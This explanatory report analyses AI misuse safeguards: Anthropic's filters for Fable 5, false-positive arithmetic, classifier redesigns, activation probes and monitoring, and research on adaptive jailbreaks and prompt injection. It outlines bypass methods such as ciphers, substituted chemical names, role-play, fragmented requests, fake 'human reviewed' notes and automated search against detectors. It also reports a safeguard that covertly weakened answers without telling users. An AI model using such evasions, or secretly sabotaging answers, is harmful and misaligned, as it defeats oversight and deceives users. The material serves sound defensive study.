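Anthropic reported at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share of exchanges must have been much smaller. If every session had 20 exchanges and the filters triggered once in each affected session, 5% of sessions would amount to 0.25% of exchanges. The rate also varied widely between users. Someone who used Fable 5 to edit a novel might never have triggered a filter, while a biologist would have triggered one constantly, because Anthropic initially sent most questions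 about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

Complaints began on the first day. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic had already described the filters as stricter than ideal and promised to narrow them. Other users reported that harmless questions set off the filters, and Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some had sessions stop in the middle of a task. A stopped session can lose a user more work than a single blocked question, especially if an agent has been running for hours.

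Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and find false positives. It acknowledged that this policy had a real downside for customers. Some business customers have good reasons not to want their code or documents kept.

The safeguard on requests about advanced AI development drew the sharpest protest. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answers without telling users. In the model's safety document, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic lists methods such as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal state, and making small changes to its weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

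The protest was larger than these numbers would suggest, and for good reason. A user who gets a notice can reword the question, complain or use another model, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may believe it, and can't report a false positive without knowing there was one. Every user also has to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage".

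Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A visible block gives attackers useful feedback, but Anthropic decided that the damage to users' trust from hiding it was worse.

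The patch for the Amazon bypass was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, again flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that exactly this had happened. She was too pessimistic about the patch, since it does stop the reported technique, but she was right that it would make the model worse for defenders.

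She also argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so those that most need help with security will have to use the filtered model, while attackers can turn to other companies' models or to open ones. This is a serious objection to a strict filter on tasks that many models can do, but it is weaker for tasks that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can do, because attackers have no other model to use.

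### Why most blocks hit harmless users

On a large service, harmless requests can outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to one. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, including 100 real attacks, and its filter blocks 95 of those attacks. The table compares two overall block rates, both close to figures Anthropic has published for different generations of its filters. The traffic and attack numbers are invented.

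| | 0.38% of exchanges blocked | 0.05% of exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks per day | 38,000 | 5,000 |
| Real attacks blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 37,905 | 4,905 |
| Share of blocks that hit harmless users | 99.75% | 98.1% |
| Harmless blocks for each attack blocked | 399 | 52 |

At the lower rate, the filter lets through more than 99.95% of harmless exchanges, but about 98% of the exchanges it blocks are still harmless. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could block only 95 harmless exchanges a day, or about one in 105,000.

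An operator therefore can't treat a single block as proof that someone meant harm. If it banned accounts on that basis, most of the people it punished would be innocent. Staff could check the blocks, but at one minute each, 5,000 blocks would take 83 hours, or a full day's work for about ten people. At the higher rate, checking them would take about 79 people.

The same arithmetic helps to judge a patch. If a patch raised the block rate from 0.05% to 0.06% and stopped a technique that attackers use five times a day, it would add 1,000 blocks a day, 995 of them on harmless exchanges. That is 199 harmless exchanges blocked for each attack stopped. If coding made up a tenth of the traffic and all the new blocks affected it, the block rate for programmers would rise by 0.1 percentage points, ten times the average increase.

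Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the five attackers would have got. Most people would accept interrupting 199 programmers to stop one attack on a hospital, but far fewer would accept it to withhold an answer that the attacker can quickly get from another model. This is why the argument about severity mattered so much for Fable 5. Unfortunately, Anthropic didn't publish the increase in false positives, so nobody outside the company can work out how many harmless requests the patch blocks for each harmful one.

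### Loosening the biology filter

Anthropic began narrowing its broadest launch filter in the summer. The filter had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, because Anthropic believed Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon and the classifiers could not yet separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

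Beneficial biology research is hard to separate from dangerous work. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A person with bad intentions can present dangerous work as this kind of research.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the repair, which the company announced on 7 August. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised constitution, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful questions and professional research that could be used for good or harm.

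In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. This mainly helped doctors, nurses and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model (by then Opus 5), so Fable 5 remained of little use for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic plans to give researchers access through separate programmes that vet them.

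The large drop in fallbacks reflects two changes. The classifier became better at telling similar questions apart, and Anthropic moved the boundary so that more questions counted as acceptable. The size of the drop suggests that many of the earlier blocks came from crude rules and could be removed without much danger. It can't show how much each change contributed, or whether the new classifier misses more attacks than the old one.

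The loosening came 59 days after the launch, about three times as long as the controls had lasted. This comparison proves little because biology and cybersecurity are so different, but relaxing a filter would generally be expected to take longer than adding a block. Engineers can test a new block on a particular attack, but to remove one they have to show that nothing dangerous will get through, including attacks that nobody has tried yet.

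### The pause in November

By the autumn, Anthropic was no longer willing to release its next models with its existing filters. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive published on 30 November, argued that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and that this had delayed some launches. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

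The pause is separate from the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. In June, by contrast, the company knew its filters were imperfect and responded by widening the safety margin and releasing Fable 5 anyway. A wider margin has limits because, as a model gets more capable, each attack the filter misses can do more damage and each harmless request it blocks deprives the user of a better answer.

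## When is it better to redesign the filter than to add a rule?

Redesigning the filter is better when it never receives the text that reveals an attack, because every new rule would have to be based on a guess about the missing text. If the filter already reads that text but doesn't recognise the attack, a new rule or another round of training is usually enough.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers got past early classifiers with false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the text. The company patched this weakness. When the testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in ways the filters didn't detect, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only patching the exploit. A classifier can learn to ignore a readable false note, but an attacker can replace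 a blocked encoding with a new one.

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025, redesigned them a year later, and published test results for each step of the redesign.

### The first version

Sharma and colleagues generated training examples from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content. To cover a new danger, they could edit the list and generate new examples. They found that the allowed categories were essential for limiting false positives.

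An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write many of the harmful examples, so the researchers used a model that had not been trained to refuse. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new attacks, some of them very long and some spread over several turns. They then mixed in a large pool of harmless requests.

The output filter has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels applied only to complete exchanges. Early in training, the researchers used the score at each token separately. They then shifted gradually to the highest score so far, which is closer to how the filter works in practice, because a single high score stops an answer permanently.

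### Two rounds of human attacks

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

A language model graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half as much detail, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the same detail as the unprotected model, the best participant answered six questions across all of their reports.

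Many of the partial successes exploited the grader more than the filters. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected points. Even so, the result is weak evidence that a usable filter could resist attacks, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and a filter that strict ought to be hard to bypass.

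The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different sets of defences. About 14% succeeded against a model with only its trained refusals, 2% with the input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. The input filter stopped most of the attacks that got past the refusals, and the output filter caught three-quarters of the rest.

A public challenge then ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, asking participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on over 300,000 chats. Four eventually got answers to all eight questions. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

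The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a novice would otherwise have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so participants could keep using any technique that worked.

### Why another rule would not have been enough

Successful participants used ciphers to get past the output filter, replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, set up role-play scenarios and used prompt injection. Later testers developed the disguised answers further and split requests into scattered fragments. Anthropic calls these two weaknesses output obfuscation and reconstruction.

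If Anthropic had added a rule against answers in which "water" stood for a nerve agent, the next attacker could have chosen "vinegar". Lowering the output filter's threshold would have caught more of these answers, but it would also have blocked harmless ones about water and vinegar. The filter needed access to the prompt to distinguish the harmful answers from the harmless ones.

### Reading the answer with the prompt

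In the January 2026 redesign, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes, each time in the context of the whole conversation. It stores its earlier calculations so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every batch.

The researchers made the exchange classifier without special training, by giving their standard input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, the answer as well as the prompt. This suggests that a filter can stop a whole class of disguises by reading more of the exchange, without learning each disguise separately. However, the old output filter was a smaller model than Haiku 3.5, so part of the improvement may have come from a stronger model reading the answers.

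Outside testers again competed for rewards, this time with eight questions. The researchers counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, so neither could do better just by blocking more.

Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old pair of filters and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, a little under half as many per query. Against the old pair, four techniques got answers to all eight questions, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one technique did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

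These counts are small. Even if the two systems had been equally weak, testers would have had roughly a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, given how many queries each system received. The 100-hour figure comes from a single discovery, so one luckier tester could have changed the comparison completely.

The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old filters and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because robustness depended mainly on the classifier in earlier tests. The reasons to expect an exchange classifier to work better are therefore stronger evidence than this one experiment.

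### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, the researchers built a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing power but doesn't block the user, so the small classifier can flag many more exchanges than a filter that blocks on its own.

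The cost per exchange is roughly

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the small classifier, *c*₂ the cost of the large one, and *f* the share of exchanges that the small one passes on. In Anthropic's cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large one costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, with 77% of that going to the small classifier.

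The cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the first exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a newer large classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and more efficient software, which together cut the cost to a third even without the cascade.

A cascade also has a weakness, since the large classifier can't block an attack that the small one lets through. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests. That works for similar attacks, but an unfamiliar one might get past the small classifier, which is the weaker of the two.

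Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these techniques drew detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The rewards evidently hadn't attracted everyone who could break it, or weren't enough to justify the effort. If any of these programmes found no universal jailbreak, that should therefore count as evidence about the people who took part as well as about the filter.

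### Probes inside the model

Most of the cascade's cost came from running a separate small model on all traffic. The researchers avoided this by using calculations that the protected model makes anyway. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

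*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of learned weights, and *b* is a learned constant. The sum in brackets is a raw score that can be any number. The function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The result, *p*ₜ, is the estimated probability that the whole exchange is harmful, based on the text up to that token.

Probes take very little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate filter would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

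A probe that judged each token separately would stop many harmless answers, since one odd token can produce a high score. In training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores over 16 tokens in a row. Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +6. The +6 token alone would give a probability of 99.8%, but the average of −1.5 gives only 18%. If all 16 tokens scored +2, the probability would be 88%. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the system stores only one number. Windows much longer than 16 tokens worked less well, perhaps because they dilute a short harmful passage.

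Training the probe is also difficult because a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Weighting every token equally would penalise the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Low scores on a harmless opening then have little effect on training, but the probe is still penalised heavily for high scores in a harmless exchange.

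The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 attack exchanges from testers whose work they had not used in training. The best version missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as the large classifier and fewer than the small one, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer. A probe may also help with requests that a smaller filter can't decode, because it reads the activations of the model that has to understand them. But activations differ between models, so engineers need to train a new probe for each one, whereas a classifier that reads text can protect several.

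### The combined system

In the final design, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. By the formula above, if the probe uses almost no compute, the total is about 0.055 units, close to an eighth of the cascade's 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold reduction the researchers report.

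| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

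Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They took 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability, and they found no universal jailbreak. Together, the three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the old one had 13 in 695,000. If all the designs were equally weak, a gap this large in favour of the newer ones would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the combined evidence is considerably stronger than the evidence for any one new design.

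The tests differed, though. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave testers sample questions and the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the newer designs may have improved by more than the table shows.

The clearest gain from the redesign is lower cost. The final system needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of the first exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The 2025 filters added 23.7% to the cost of the model they protected.

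The redesign cut refusals by about a third compared with Anthropic's newer implementation of the old design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the small 2025 test, where it was within the margin of error. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

The 0.05% figure also applies only to a December 2025 trial in which Anthropic ran the filter on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It is weak evidence about later models with wider safety margins, such as Fable 5.

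### Where a redesign helps less

All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about in dangerous detail. Cybersecurity is harder because, as with the "fix this code" requests to Fable 5, neither the prompt nor the answer necessarily reveals what the person intends. A redesigned filter can use evidence that an earlier one did not use, but only if the exchange contains that evidence.

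Anthropic also designed the filters, chose the questions, built the grader and published the results. Outside testers and the company's admission that experts broke the cascade make the results more credible than those of a purely internal test. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for these filters since May 2025. That is encouraging, but it doesn't cover techniques people keep private. By October, the company's own automated attacker was also matching or beating the best human submissions against newer versions within two days.

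### Patching while the redesign is under way

An operator can usually do both, using a temporary rule during the months that a redesign may take. When deciding how to respond to a jailbreak, Anthropic considers how widely known it is, how well it works, how much effort each fix would take and how the fix would affect legitimate users. The case for a redesign is strongest when testers keep reporting techniques that share a cause.

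Many techniques do seem to share causes. Anthropic found that many of the universal jailbreaks reported to it exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing those weaknesses may also stop some jailbreaks that nobody has reported. This is the main advantage of a redesign over a list of rules. But the company admits that fixing the jailbreaks found by its reward programme and outside testers took longer than it had hoped.

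A new design can also introduce new faults, including bugs in the surrounding software. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a team that relies only on automatic tests may tune its filter to a few familiar cases. Before a significant change, Anthropic therefore generally runs a separate reward programme on the new system. This slows a redesign, but a mistake in the main filter could expose every forbidden subject at once, and usually does more damage than a faulty rule for one attack.

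### A review after the answer

Anthropic has since added a layer that also reuses the main model's work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each answer, telling Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the system has already processed and stored the conversation.

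On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the December 2025 filter refused, so it would be far too high for blocking, but it is more acceptable for a review that doesn't interrupt the user. The method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and its assessments should improve with each new model.

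None of these layers can protect traffic that doesn't pass through them. Anthropic checks its coverage by sending identical test prompts to its own service and to the cloud platforms that offer its models, and comparing what the filters block. Yet *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months. Improving the classifiers would not have helped, because someone had to notice that they were missing and connect them.

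## What happens when attackers adapt to the filter?

An adaptive attacker keeps changing an attack until it gets past a particular defence. Someone attacking a real service can retry after every block, can see which attempts got through, and usually knows roughly what kind of filter the company uses.

Companies publish a lot about how their filters work, so attackers rarely start from nothing. Security researchers have assumed since the 19th century that attackers know a system's design. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this knowledge helps against MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction for it probably came from material the agent read, so MELON raises an alarm. On one open model,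 an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. Secrecy therefore gave some protection but did not stop most attacks.

### The signal in a block

A combination lock with four digits has 10,000 settings. A thief who can only check whether the lock opens needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs at most 40 tries, because the clicks show when a guess is partly right.

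An attacker who can see a classifier's score can learn from blocked requests. If rewording a request lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.85, the attacker knows that the change helped. Chatbot users normally see only whether the filter blocked them. Nasr and colleagues point out that with only a yes or no, an automated search is close to random guessing, because it can't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

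Even so, a yes-or-no verdict from the filter helps an attacker who can also see the model's answers. In the CISPA experiment, it roughly tripled the success rate.

The signal that a visible block gives attackers was part of the dispute over Fable 5's hidden safeguard on AI development. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, programs connected to the model also received a reason for each block. In the longer version of the statement, quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company says it expects more false positives because a visible safeguard is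 easier to work around and so has to block more to stay robust.

A filter needs a wider safety margin when attackers can see which prompts get through. Suppose an attacker rewords one dangerous request many times, and the classifier's scores for these versions are normally distributed with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A filter that blocks scores of 0.5 and above stops about 98% of them. An attacker who sends one version and can't tell whether the answer is genuine will usually fail, but one who sends 1,000 and sees which ones pass will find about 23 that work. To cut that to one, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 0.39, which would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.39 and 0.5.

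Hiding the block only partly helps, because an attacker who can check the answers will still find out which attempts worked. An attacker who asks for code, for instance, can run it. Instructions for a weapon are much harder to check, so hiding the block would probably slow attackers more there.

### Twelve defences and a stronger test

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences to find out how much the developers' own tests had overrated them. The developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero. Developers of such defences had typically tested them against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose automated attacks that used little computing power and weren't adapted to the defence.

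Image recognition researchers made the same mistake years earlier. They repeatedly published defences against doctored pictures, which other researchers broke with variants of simple, known attacks. In a 2017 paper, two researchers bypassed ten detection methods. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language models are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago.

The researchers used four families of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search, and human testers. All four repeatedly propose attempts, score them, and use the best to improve the next round. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They didn't tightly limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, rather than what resources that would take.

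| Kind of defence | Number tested | Results of the stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% success against all three, including two that had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100%, including 96% against one with a reported rate of 2% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 90% or more against three, 71% against the fourth |
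| A secret check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 2 | Up to 95% against MELON; the other failed in every case |

The researchers checked every success by hand because automatic graders are also models that an attack can fool. In one experiment, the attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so a high score did not show that it had beaten the defence.

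These results show that a low success rate for old attacks is little evidence that a defence will withstand someone who studies it, though they don't prove that every possible defence will fail. Nasr and colleagues add that even a strong test can't prove a defence secure. At best, skilled people try hard to break it and fail, and the strength of that evidence depends on their effort.

### How the filters did

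The four filters were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads messages and files that may contain hidden instructions. The attacker could make up to 800 attempts at each task and received the filter's score as well as its verdict.

The table shows the results for filters protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The fourth column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, leaving out tasks where the search never succeeded. The last column shows how well the agent did its ordinary work.

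| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a test with fixed attacks can overstate a filter's protection. It stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive search got past it on 71% of the tasks. It was still the strongest of the four filters, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as with no filter. PromptGuard barely interfered with the agent's work but stopped very few attacks.

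The filters lengthened the attacker's search from 13 attempts to between 21 and 46, but a program can make 46 attempts in minutes. Choosing a different model sometimes helped as much as adding a filter. With GPT-5 Mini and no filter, the search succeeded on 75% of the tasks and took 58 attempts.

Many of the successful injections resembled ordinary business notes, such as a reminder about a company procedure. A filter that checked such a note out of context couldn't block it without also blocking many genuine notes. Combining several filters didn't solve this problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

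These results don't directly apply to the filters that companies use against weapons questions. Three of the four filters were small classifiers that looked for signs of prompt injection. An output filter for chemical weapons can look for the dangerous content, which the attacker needs in the output, even if it is disguised. The attacker also saw the filter's score, which a commercial service would normally hide. The experiment is strong evidence against small injection detectors and fixed tests, but only moderate evidence about larger systems such as Anthropic's.

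### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 people tried to plant instructions that an AgentDojo agent would follow. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and whether each attempt had worked. They weren't told which defence, if any, was in place, but they beat every challenge.

Most individual attempts failed. When PromptGuard protected GPT-5 Mini, only about 1% of submissions succeeded, compared with 24% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in the 2024 contest over secret strings, the defence still failed because attackers made so many attempts.

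The researchers compared people with the automated search on 29 combinations of model and defence. The search beat 69% within 800 attempts, while the participants together beat all 29. Only three people tried every combination. The best beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Counting all participants as one attacker gives them an advantage in this comparison, since several hundred people had a chance at each challenge and the search ran only once. But a public service also faces many people trying separately, and only one of them needs to succeed.

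Automated attacks also work on newer commercial models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) tested both models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Fixed disguises almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search succeeded on 11.5% of the requests with Opus 4.8 and 6.1% with Fable 5, and it usually needed only one or two rounds of changes and no human expert.

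Those rates are far below the 90% in the 2025 tests, so the defences of commercial models seem to have become much stronger. However, the rates depend on the judgement of a panel of three models. Anthropic's strictest filters also cover only a few subjects, so many of the successful attacks may have involved requests that only the model's trained refusal was supposed to stop. The study is better evidence that adaptive attacks beat fixed ones than of how well any particular filter works.

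### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is more informative than a success rate because every system the institute had tested by December 2025 eventually failed. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that got answers about biological misuse from the older model. Doing the same with the newer model took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new technique.

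| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

Biology is among the best-defended subjects, so the 40-fold increase doesn't describe safeguards in general. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Resistance depended mainly on how much work the company had put into its defences.

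The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and the company strengthened its system. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, and they seemed to cause little or no loss of the model's abilities (a "jailbreak tax"). OpenAI worked to block each reported technique before the launch, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

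An outside attacker would face more work than these hours suggest. The institute's testers could read OpenAI's exact policies and the reasoning of its monitoring model, and they saw the classifier's label after every attempt. They are also among the most experienced people in the field, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. But a real attacker has no deadline and can stop after finding a jailbreak for the one task they care about.

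No comparable time is available for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks. The improvement in refusals is large, but the test results don't measure how many hours a determined expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

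### A simple race

The time to find a bypass means little without the time to close it. Suppose one attacker needs *A* hours to find a new bypass and the company needs *D* hours to close it. The attacker then starts searching again. Each cycle lasts *A* + *D* hours, and the system is open for *D* of them:

share of time open = *D* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

Testers took 100 hours to find the one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier. If attackers need 100 hours to find each new jailbreak and a patch takes 24 hours, the system is vulnerable 24/124 of the time, or 19%. If the patch takes 18 days, the upper limit for the Fable 5 patch, the system is vulnerable 81% of the time.

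| Time to find a bypass | Closed in 1 hour | Closed in 24 hours | Closed in 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 14% | 80% | 99% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 19% | 81% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.1% | 2% | 30% |

The share of time a system is vulnerable depends only on the ratio of *A*, the time an attacker needs to find a new bypass, to *D*, the time the company needs to patch it. Halving the patch time therefore helps exactly as much as doubling the time an attacker needs. A company that wants its system to be vulnerable at most 1% of the time needs *A* to be at least 99 times *D*. If a patch takes 24 hours, each new bypass would have to take an attacker at least 2,376 hours to find.

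The figures in the table are illustrations because the model is simplified. In it, a single attacker searches continuously, uses each bypass immediately and starts searching again only when that bypass stops working. The company notices each bypass immediately, and every bypass takes equally long to find.

### Where the race model breaks down

The time an attack takes depends on how many hours a day the attacker works. A person who works 40 hours a week needs two and a half weeks, or 420 hours of elapsed time, to do 100 hours of work. With a 24-hour patch, the system would then be open about 5% of the time instead of 19%. A program can run continuously and do many searches in parallel, so it might finish 100 hours of work in less than a day.

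Many people search at once. If ten attackers each need 100 hours on average, one of them will find something about every ten hours. Even if they all stopped searching whenever a bypass was open, a 24-hour patch would leave the system open 71% of the time. In practice they would go on searching, and several bypasses would be open together. If *N* attackers make their discoveries at random, at a steady average rate, the share of time with at least one open bypass is

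1 − e^(−*ND*/*A*)

For ten attackers, this comes to 91%. However, the system would be open to all ten only if they shared their discoveries.

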